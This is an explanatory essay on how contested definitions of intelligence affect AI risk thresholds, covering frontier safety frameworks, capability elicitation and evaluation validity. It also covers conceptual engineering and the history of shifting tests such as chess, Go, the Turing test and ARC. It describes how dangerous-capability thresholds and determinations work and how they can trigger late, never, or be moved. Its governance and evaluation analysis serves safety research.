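# How disputes over what counts as intelligence affect AI risk thresholds

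## What a risk threshold is and how a definition gets into it

A risk threshold is a stated level of ability, use or estimated risk at which a developer or the law requires someone to act. Legislators write thresholds into statutes, and companies write them into frontier safety policies, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has several incompatible definitions but roughly means AI with human-level ability across most tasks. OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, and under its policy that rating, not the AGI label, triggered the safeguards described in its *Safety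 overview* (2026).

A narrower word changed what the company had to do, but a famous and much-disputed one did not. Arguments about intelligence may matter little to safety policy, or they may recur as arguments about what the narrower words mean, where fewer people notice them. Understanding how a threshold is put together helps us tell which.

### From a feared harm to a duty

A risk threshold has five parts: a feared harm, the concept chosen to identify what makes a system dangerous, a test or proxy for that concept, a cut-off, and a determination. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. The determination is the decision that a given system has or has not crossed the line, together with the consequence of that decision. The lower of the two biological and chemical thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety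 policy, has all five parts.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Britain's National Risk Register sets the lower bound for "catastrophic" at 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body, knew of no standard figure among developers. Legal terms vary too, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both "catastrophic" risks under a Californian statute and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. The definition of harm determines which abilities get measured. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework because persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, so no degree of persuasiveness by itself crosses a threshold in that document.

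The feared event in the biological case is a terrorist attack with a known agent. The concept that OpenAI chose to stand for the danger is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices: help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables someone with a basic technical background to create a known threat. It could have chosen another kind of yardstick. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three. Training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model, is easy to measure early and a very imperfect guide to danger. Estimated risk is closest to what people care about, but the estimates are still highly unreliable. Ability falls in between, and so they advise companies to use estimated risk to work out where ability thresholds should lie, and then to rely mainly on ability when making decisions. (They keep the name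 "risk threshold" for limits on estimated risk alone, a narrower sense of the term.)

Whatever a threshold measures, someone has to turn a loose idea into a definition and the definition into a test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme for this from political science: the background concept in all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the measurements themselves. The scheme separates disputes about whether the definition captures what mattered from disputes about whether the test captures the definition, which are easy to confuse. For example, two biologists could agree on all of a model's scores and still disagree about whether a graduate with a single laboratory course is a "novice".

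OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and also check whether the model can work with tools, for instance to order materials online. How much a model's answers about a weapon reveal about its ability to help make one depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. The paper's first example of something that nobody can measure directly is "intelligence". The sample comes from research conferences, not from companies'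 in-house tests for dangerous abilities, so the percentages can't be applied directly to those tests, although construct validity is difficult to establish there too.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a partial check on whether tests measure what they are meant to. Tests of one ability should agree with one another, and agree less with tests of something else. If four tests of mathematical reasoning rank the same models in four different orders, at least some of them are measuring something other than mathematical reasoning.

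The next step is the cut-off, and for its automated tests OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, the scores at which a model may have reached the level of concern. The threshold itself contains no number, only the word "meaningful". By contrast, American aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, an example from Koessler and colleagues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, scored OpenAI at 20% for defining its risk tolerance and found no explicit link between its ability thresholds and its own figure for severe harm. Knowing how many deaths OpenAI regards as severe therefore doesn't tell a reader how much help to a novice is too much.

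An internal panel of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test scores but makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If it finds that a model has crossed the lower ("High") threshold, the model needs safeguards before release. If the model has crossed the upper ("Critical") threshold, it also needs them during development. People can dispute the burden of proof at this point. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which is a weaker finding than that Astra has it. A rule triggered by the weaker finding will apply sooner on the same evidence.

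### Three kinds of definition

Take a plain question: can this system do a junior chemist's work?

A behavioural definition applies a concept according to what a system does in a test, regardless of how it does it. For example, chemists could grade the system's work on a month's worth of typical tasks (planning a synthesis, reading a spectrum, writing up a failed reaction) without knowing who produced it. If the grades match a junior chemist's, the system meets the definition.

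A functional definition applies the concept according to the role that states or processes play inside the system. Under this definition, the answer is yes only if something in the system plays the role that a chemist's grasp of reactions does, so that the system works out the product of an unfamiliar reaction from the structure of the molecules instead of matching the question to memorized text. Two systems with identical grades could therefore get different verdicts. The drawback is that somebody has to examine the system's internal workings and know what to look for.

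A capability-based definition concerns what a system could do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Much depends on those conditions, which include what software the system can use, how long it has, how much extra training it gets, and who does the laboratory work. One common form is the substitution test, which is whether the system can replace a specified kind of human worker or expert. For example, a system might pass if a laboratory could use it instead of filling a junior post and lose nothing.

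The three kinds of definition can give different verdicts in ordinary cases. A model that refuses every chemistry request fails the behavioural test but may easily pass the capability-based one. A model that has memorised the month's tasks passes the behavioural test but fails the functional one, and it also fails the capability-based one if the stated conditions include new problems. The behavioural and capability-based kinds differ in what would show a verdict to be wrong. If the refusing model turns out to be an excellent chemist once its refusals are removed, the behavioural verdict is still an accurate report of the test, but a capability-based "no" was a mistake. This difference remains even though, as a sceptic could fairly point out, the main evidence of what a system could do is what it does.

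Elicitation is meant to guard against that mistake by using tools, prompting and extra training to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. OpenAI describes testing models at their highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), its testers should also try further training, because an attacker could. Even then, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools may later get more out of the same model. One genuine success is therefore enough to show that a model has an ability, but even many failures may only mean that testers haven't yet found the right way to elicit it.

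METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. Magic's and xAI's policies had thresholds but no such commitment. Without elicitation, a capability-based definition becomes in practice a behavioural one, because the system is judged only on what it did during the test.

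### Ten skills and one cut-off

People who agree on the kind of definition and on every test score can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold if they combine the scores differently. Suppose a threshold concerns an ability made up of ten skills, and the cut-off is 80. A model scores 90 on nine of the skills and 10 on the last. If the definition averages the skills, the model gets (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82 and has crossed the threshold. If the definition requires at least 80 on every skill, the model hasn't crossed it, because it scored only 10 on one of them.

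Which rule is better depends on the harm. If the scores were percentage chances of completing ten independent steps of an attack, all of them necessary, the model would have a 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%, chance of completing the whole attack alone. If a human accomplice who never fails took over the tenth step, the chance would rise to 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The weakest-skill rule therefore identifies the main obstacle for a model acting alone, but it is the wrong rule for a model working with a competent criminal, who supplies the skill the model lacks.

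Google DeepMind's policy uses something close to the weakest-skill rule. In a passage that METR quote, it defines its thresholds as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm. What goes into that set depends on who else is in the scenario when the company draws it up. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks also treated what they measured as a composite. They recommend measuring each part separately, which would at least let whoever makes the determination see the 10.

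### Late, early, never or moved

A badly chosen definition can make a threshold trigger too late, too early or never. It can also leave the threshold vague enough for someone to move as AI systems get close to it.

Safety critics usually worry that a threshold will take effect too late. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity depends on whether a model automates attacks or the discovery of weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything, in which case the harm would come before the model met the definition.

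A threshold is triggered too early when the proxy reaches it before the model is dangerous. A model may score high because it saw the questions in training, or a large training run may produce a model that isn't very dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says capability thresholds are more directly linked to hazards than compute thresholds are, but warns that, used alone, they can miss how people would use a system after release. False alarms cost money and delay useful work, and they probably make people more likely to dismiss the next alarm.

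A trigger may never come if the concept has no agreed test, or if its bar is so high that the harm can happen well below it. Forecasts show how much the wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Both dates now look late, and the second also depends on how fast employers adopt the technology. Still, a law that took effect at "human-level AI" without defining the phrase could have referred to either milestone.

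In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was doing so in August 2026, with models "approaching or reaching" its critical thresholds. Revising a rule in light of better knowledge isn't a distortion in itself, and OpenAI did go on to rate Astra as Critical under the existing wording. The risk is that a company can rewrite its own threshold just as its models approach or reach it. A company can also shift a threshold without changing the text, by letting the baseline drift. If it counts only the risk its model adds to what rivals have already released, each release makes the next look smaller, an effect the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

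A rival hypothesis, which has a good deal of support, is that disputes over intelligence do little harm because working thresholds avoid the word. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses "intelligence" only in its statement of the company's mission, not in any of its six ability thresholds, and METR found that the threats companies most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Panelists at a September 2025 roundtable in the US Capitol broadly agreed that confusion over "AGI" hampers policymakers, and participants wanted definitions based on what systems can do, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). Sarma and colleagues add that people still disagree substantially about timelines and risks even when they share definitions and data, so better wording would not end the argument.

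The terms used in place of "intelligence" are disputed too. Speakers at the same roundtable settled on "reasoning" as the ability that matters most, but its meaning is almost as contested. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes, as its early indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". A research scientist reads, guesses, designs experiments, notices when a result is too good, and decides what is worth doing next. A system might beat every human at most of these tasks and be poor at the rest, and deciding whether it counts as superhuman raises the ten-skill problem again. If it does count, the 2025 framework would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

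## How philosophers assess and redesign contested concepts

Anyone who writes "superhuman research-scientist agent" into a safety policy has to decide what the phrase covers, including in cases that ordinary English doesn't settle. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering, which means assessing concepts and deliberately redesigning them for a purpose. One example comes from astronomy. By 2006 astronomers had found several bodies that resembled the nine known planets, but they had no binding rule for whether to count them as planets. The International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto no longer qualified, which left eight planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* calls this case "largely unproblematic", and it probably helped that the new definition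 didn't require anyone to take any action over Pluto.

### Carnap's fish

The astronomers' decision was an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term from the 1940s for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves a theoretical purpose. One of his examples was "fish", which in everyday use covered almost everything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that this concept suits fishmongers but not biologists, who replaced it with one that Carnap labelled "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. The new concept excluded whales, even though people had been confident that whales were fish.

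To explicate a concept, philosophers first say which uses of the old word they want to replace. Because the old concept is inexact, they do this with examples (such as "true" as in a true sentence, but not a true friend). Then they write rules for the new concept. Carnap thought it made no sense to call the result right or wrong, because an inexact concept can have several decent replacements. He instead judged a replacement by how well it met four requirements. It should be similar enough to the old concept that people can use it in most of the same cases, although he allowed considerable differences. It should be exact, with explicit rules that connect it to other well-defined concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

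These requirements often conflict, as *Working Definition* in A General Theory of Intelligence notes. An exact, simple definition of an everyday word tends to drift from the word's usual meaning, while a definition that stays close to everyday use can leave a theory too uncertain to be fruitful. "Piscis" gives up some similarity and gains a lot of fruitfulness, but a definition can give up too much similarity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but have nothing to do with intelligence.

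Chen uses the four requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen ranks prediction highest, after adding the ability to benefit from one's predictions. But Chen wants a definition that allows fair comparison between people and machines, and a definition could do that very well and still be useless in a safety policy. Carnap's idea of fruitfulness has the same limit, because it favours concepts that support laws of nature. Those are useful to a biologist, but a legislator needs a concept that picks out the systems that call for safeguards. Alan Turing had a different aim in 1950, when he replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game that people could play.

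Sometimes it is best to split one term into two. Carnap noticed that scholars who argued over the definition of "probability" were trying to define different things: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often something happens in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains a similar ambiguity in "confirm". Evidence confirms a hypothesis in the absolute sense if the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above a fixed threshold, and in the incremental sense if the evidence raises its probability.

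That difference could change a determination. Suppose a test result raises the probability that a model can guide a novice to a working weapon from 2% to 10%. The result confirms the danger incrementally, because it raises the probability, but not absolutely if the bar is 50%. If a policy requires safeguards when testers "find evidence" of an ability, two careful readers could agree about what the model can do and still disagree about whether the policy requires safeguards.

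### What a concept is for

The philosopher Sally Haslanger widened the project beyond science. An MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) handout on her 2000 paper about gender and race distinguishes several ways of asking what something is. One can ask what people mean by the word, or what their usage tracks in the world. Haslanger preferred the ameliorative approach, which asks what the concept is for and which concept would serve that purpose best. Her purpose was social justice, so she was willing to depart from the ordinary meanings of "woman" and "race". Thomasson, in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, treats words in general as tools and recommends a kind of reverse engineering, in which we work out what job has made a term useful, then decide whether that job is worth doing and whether the term still does it.

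*The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (van de Poel, 2025) divides assessing and redesigning a concept into four questions: what it currently means, what it is for, where it fails, and what new version would work. Control over self-driving cars is one example. On the usual understanding, someone controls an outcome if they can causally influence it. In driving, the concept is meant to reduce the risk that drivers impose on others and to show who is responsible. Causal influence serves neither purpose well when the car drives itself, since a passenger who could have grabbed the wheel had influence only in a fairly weak sense. The proposed replacement is "meaningful human control", which requires that the system respond to a person's reasons and, roughly, that its behaviour be traceable to a human who understands it.

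van de Poel doesn't think that every concept can go through this process. "Control in self-driving cars" has a definite function, which gives the designer something to aim at. "Control" in general does not, and neither do "freedom", "nature" or "responsibility". People use these generic concepts for too many purposes, and a change in one disturbs many others. "Intelligence" isn't among van de Poel's examples, but it looks generic on this account: schools, psychologists, spies and software companies all use it for different things. "Meaningful counterfactual assistance to novices", the phrase in OpenAI's biological threshold, is about as specific as a concept gets. So there is a principled reason for safety policies to avoid the famous word, beyond a wish to stay out of arguments.

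Herman Cappelen, who wrote one of the field's central books, doubts that anyone can redesign a concept on purpose. A review of his *Fixing Language* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that conceptual engineering is a process we have "little or no control over". What a word means depends on many overlapping causes, most of them outside any speaker's head, and he thinks the way they combine is usually inscrutable. Schroeter and Schroeter (2020), in *Inscrutability and Its Discontents*, reject the inscrutability claim and argue that Cappelen's most radical conclusions weaken without it. Thomasson compares meanings to social norms, which are hard to change but do change, sometimes because a government or professional body formally stipulates a new rule.

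Both sides have a point about thresholds. OpenAI can stipulate what "Critical" means in its own policy, but it could not stop journalists from using "AGI" however they like. Within the policy, the problem is closer to too much control over meaning than to the lack of control that worries Cappelen, because the policy's owner can largely decide what its words mean, even after a model has come close to a threshold.

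### Changing the subject

The best-known objection to redesigning concepts comes from P. F. Strawson, who wrote in 1963 that to give exact scientific rules for an everyday concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) describes the general worry that an answer about Gs does not answer a question about Fs.

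Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so losing the original problem may not matter. That may be true of some puzzles about truth or existence, but it doesn't help with a safety threshold, because better wording doesn't remove the concern that people might die.

Cappelen argues that people can stay on the same topic while a word's meaning shifts, much as two people can say "the same thing" in slightly different senses. This is his answer to the objection that changing a word's meaning changes the topic. Sundell thinks the answer works against the version of the objection that rests on ordinary judgements about whether speakers have changed topic, but fails against another version that rests on philosophical grounds.

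A different reply appeals to function, and W. V. Quine's treatment of ordered pairs in mathematics is the clearest example. An ordered pair (x, y) is two things in a certain order, and mathematicians need only one fact about such pairs, that (x, y) = (z, w) exactly when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. So (1, 2) becomes {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) becomes {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets, as they should be. Nobody who talked about ordered pairs had nested sets in mind, but that doesn't matter, because the definition guarantees the one fact mathematicians need.

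Philosophers haven't settled the change of subject objection. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) finds both the appeal to topics and the appeal to function inadequate, and argues instead that the objection has less force than it seems. De Donato-Rodríguez (2025), in *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering*, describes an alternative proposal, to think of the engineer as inventing new concepts rather than repairing old ones. *The Old Problem Problem* says that after sixty years the objection still lacks a fully satisfactory treatment.

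Thresholds give a concrete example of this danger. Suppose a legislature worries about models that could help a novice release a pathogen, and sets the threshold at 80% on a fixed exam of 200 virology questions. This threshold is more precise than "could help a novice". It even fits the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's definition of precision, which Carnap liked. On that definition, one expression is more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations. When the law passes, the exam works, because the models that could help a novice are the ones that score above 80%.

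Three years later, a small model trained on textbooks scores 88% but can't tell a beginner why an experiment failed. A second model scores 74% but can watch a beginner through a camera and correct each mistake. The law now covers the first model and doesn't cover the second, which is the one lawmakers feared. Every determination under the law is accurate, but it is now about exam results rather than danger. Making the original phrase precise ruled out some interpretations, but it didn't guarantee that the remaining one would continue to match the harm.

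The appeal to function is more convincing for AI risk thresholds than it is in philosophy, because a threshold has a stated purpose and people can check whether it serves it. Kuratowski could prove that his definition of the ordered pair met its one condition. There is no such proof that an exam score will keep separating dangerous models from harmless ones, so people have to keep checking that it does.

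### Is "intelligence" essentially contested?

Perhaps some concepts can't be fixed by redesign. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that disputes about art, democracy and the Christian life never end, even though the people in them are neither confused nor arguing in bad faith. Each side has respectable arguments and evidence, but no argument can resolve the dispute.

Gallie explained essentially contested concepts with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no judges. The "champions" are whichever team plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters argue that their team is the best and that its strength matters most. Gallie drew seven conditions from the example. The first five define an essentially contested concept, and the last two distinguish it from a word that merely runs different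 concepts together.

| Gallie's condition | In the imaginary sport | For "intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Champions play the game best | Usually, though psychologists also use it as a neutral measure |
| The achievement has several parts | Speed, direction, height, swerve, spin | Yes: memory, reasoning, learning and others |
| People can weight the parts differently | One side prizes speed, another direction | Yes, as Chen's six definitions suggest |
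| New circumstances can change what counts | A different alley may favour another style | Yes |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use | Supporters try to convert one another | Yes, at least among specialists |
| All sides look back to a shared exemplar | An admired earlier team | Doubtful |
| The rivalry helps develop what the exemplar achieved | Teams improve by competing for supporters | Unclear |

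*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), which sets out a framework for judging claims about AGI, also finds that "intelligence" has several of these properties. The paper leaves the exemplar undecided and relies only on the prediction that more evidence about what systems can do won't end the disagreement.

Gallie used the exemplar to answer the objection that the speed team and the direction team may be playing different games. He said they are playing the same game if each team developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of an earlier team whose authority they all accept. The obvious exemplar for intelligence is the human mind, since most definitions started from something that people do well. Gallie didn't require an exemplar to be very precise. For democracy he accepted a vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and for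 art several separate traditions.

However, some parties to the argument don't accept the human mind as the authoritative exemplar. If intelligence means maximising rewards, for any agent in any environment, humans are only one example of it, and possibly not a very good one. Chen complains that existing definitions are too centred on humans, which suggests that Chen doesn't accept the exemplar either. By Gallie's own test, then, people who define intelligence by human abilities and people who define it for all possible agents may be using one word for two concepts, like the scholars of probability. "Intelligence" probably meets Gallie's conditions within the human-centred camp but not across the whole debate.

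Where people have run two concepts together, rule-makers can resolve much of the dispute by separating them. Where the concept is genuinely contested, waiting for one side to win would be a mistake, since none will. Legislatures routinely write electoral laws that say who may vote without first settling what democracy is. Gallie thought the value of a continuing contest depended on the harm it did, and would have judged the imaginary sport in his example differently if it had impoverished the players or divided them into savage factions. An argument about intelligence may do some good if it continues for decades in journals, but it delays safeguards if a threshold depends on its outcome.

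### Cases nobody foresaw

Avoiding contested words doesn't solve everything, because the definitions of uncontested words have gaps too. In the 1940s, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture". He imagined a substance that passed all the chemical tests for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. The existing definition doesn't settle whether the substance is gold, because nobody had thought of such a case. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because we can't say exactly which existing piles count as heaps, whereas the definition of "gold" could classify every sample found so far and still not settle a future one.

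The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A family car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether roller skates or a child's electric toy car count. Hart thought such cases were unavoidable for two reasons. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts. And because they haven't foreseen the toy car, they haven't decided how much quiet in the park they would give up to let children play there. Somebody has to make that choice when the case arises. Rule-makers can try to avoid this by rigidly fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, but then they decide unforeseen cases without knowing what those cases involve.

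A threshold for AI could run into the same trouble even if it uses no philosophical terms. A rule might apply when "a model" can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Testers try one copy and it fails. A customer then runs 500 copies as a team, with each checking the others' work, and the team succeeds. It is unclear whether "a model" has carried out the attack. The people who wrote the rule may never have considered this question, and they might all agree about what intelligence is.

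### Keeping a concept working

Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that if new technology keeps producing cases like this, much conceptual engineering will be repair work. When a technology has disrupted a concept, they say, the aim is more often to keep the whole set of concepts doing what it did before. Most writers on the subject assume instead that the aim is to improve a concept.

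Their historical case is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients breathing indefinitely even though their brains showed no significant activity. Doctors and families didn't know whether these patients were alive, so they didn't know whether switching off the machine would be killing or whether surgeons could take organs for transplant. The new concept of brain death, together with rules about how to treat brain-dead patients, let doctors go on using the distinction between living and dead patients to decide what to do. It wasn't a better concept of death than the one people had in 1930, when nobody needed a new one.

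New technology can also leave people with too many concepts. Hopster and Löhr discuss whether a person and a robot could love each other. If love depends only on how one speaks and behaves, a good enough robot qualifies, but if it requires the right emotions and intentions, present robots don't. The first definition is behavioural and the second is functional, as in the junior chemist example. They add that companies selling such robots would benefit from the behavioural definition, and that it would probably spread if those companies were left to choose.

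An obvious objection is that repairing a broken concept is just one way of improving it. Hopster and Löhr partly concede this. They say brain death was an improvement on the confusion that ventilators had caused, but not obviously on the situation before ventilators existed. The choice of baseline is also important for thresholds. Suppose a company adopts a threshold that protects people well, then rewrites it after new kinds of model make it unworkable. The company can truthfully call the new version an improvement on the unworkable one, even if it protects people less than the original first did. Someone who asks whether the threshold still serves its original purpose as well as it once did will notice the loss.

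### Five questions for a definition

These arguments lead to five questions about any definition in a risk threshold. As with Carnap's requirements, the answers are matters of degree and can conflict. For example, an exam score is easy to test but may track the harm badly, while "could help a novice" may track the harm well but is hard to test.

1. Does it track the harm? The systems that could cause the feared harm should fall on one side of the line, and as few others as possible should fall there with them. A definition that fails here has changed the subject, however exact it is.
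2. Can it be tested in advance? Someone has to be able to apply it before the harm happens, and early enough to put safeguards in place.
3. Do independent assessors agree? If competent people with the same evidence reach different determinations, the wording still allows more than one interpretation, or the parts of the concept have no agreed weights.
4. Does it survive new kinds of system? No definition covers every future case, but some depend heavily on what AI systems happened to look like when the authors wrote them.
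5. Who may revise it? Somebody will have to, because of open texture if nothing else. It matters whether that person gains from a particular verdict, whether outsiders can see and challenge the change, and whether the new version has to do the job that the old one was written for.

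## How the idea of intelligence changed after each AI milestone

A definition used in a risk threshold should still apply when new kinds of AI system appear, and the history of the word "intelligence" is discouraging. Since the 1990s, machines have passed one proposed test of intelligence after another, and each time many people decided that the test hadn't measured intelligence after all. They may have been protecting human pride, they may have learned something about the test, or they may not have been the same people who proposed it. The explanation matters to rule-makers because protecting a rule against bad faith requires different safeguards than leaving room for honest correction.

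### The AI effect

In this pattern, usually called the AI effect, people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the idea famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the "theorem" that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. But in his *CV*, Tesler quotes his remark, made around 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

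The popular version of Tesler's theorem is about what gets called "AI". Companies stopped advertising speech recognition as AI once every phone had it, and this harmed no one. Tesler's own version is about what counts as intelligence. He wrote that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so they say that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

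In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern from the researchers' side. Whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that it wasn't thinking. She called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The critics may have been different people each time, so showing that anyone changed their mind requires dated statements from the same person before and after a milestone.

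### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter went further in 1979, guessing that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence, not just skill at chess. He thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry.

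In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It searched some 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when an earlier version of the machine won a game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that month that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

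Hofstadter had guessed that playing chess this well takes general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. His change of view looks like a textbook retreat, but he was correcting a factual mistake. He could have kept the guess only by crediting Deep Blue with general intelligence, which would have been silly. Newell and Shaw had both died by 1997, and Newell, Shaw and Simon hadn't committed themselves to much in their 1958 paper. They hedged with "would seem to" and didn't say what it would mean if a machine won by searching far more positions than any person could. Nobody had fixed a criterion for intelligence that Deep Blue then met.

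John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in 1997 that his colleagues had let chess turn from a useful test of AI into a sport. He compared them to geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing.

### Go

Attention moved to Go. Deep Blue's method would not work there, because a Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess. In July 1997 George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was beginning to become "as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a win might take a hundred years.

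In March 2016, less than nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from games against itself. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and evaluate positions, and its search concentrated on those moves.

The complaint about brute force no longer fitted well, so sceptics relied on another one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in January 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten the European champion but had not yet played Lee, that board games are a long way from the open-ended real world. He was still making much the same argument ten years later, so he did not change his standard as AI improved. Lee had regarded AlphaGo as a mere machine that calculated probabilities, but its 37th move in the second game persuaded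 him that it was creative. Johnson's sentence could not settle their disagreement, because "as good as the real thing" did not specify anything to measure.

### The Turing test

Turing's 1950 game tests whether people can tell a machine from a person in typed conversation. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance. Their main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance against the strongest systems. They analysed 1,023 games.

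OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, meaning that interrogators picked it as the human over the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56%. Both had instructions to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and knows little about the world. With only an instruction to convince the interrogator they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama 38%. GPT-4o, also without the character, won 21%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

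Jones and Bergen concluded that the two models had passed the Turing test, but wrote in the same paper that it tests humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. Their data support this distinction, even though it may look like a quick instance of the AI effect. The test put ELIZA level with GPT-4o and doubled a model's score when the model pretended to be an ill-informed teenager, which a good measure of intelligence shouldn't do. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. The objection was also not new, since Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that human judges are too easily fooled back to 1964.

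Jones and Bergen defined in advance what would count as passing their Turing test, which nobody had done for chess or Go, but there was no agreement on what a pass would show. The result matters for safety whether or not it is evidence of intelligence, because a fraudster can use a program that strangers mistake for a person. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and a rule about impersonation could use the test for that purpose.

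### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet created the first ARC benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test how well a system copes with problems it hasn't seen before. "AGI" was added to the name later and has caused some confusion.

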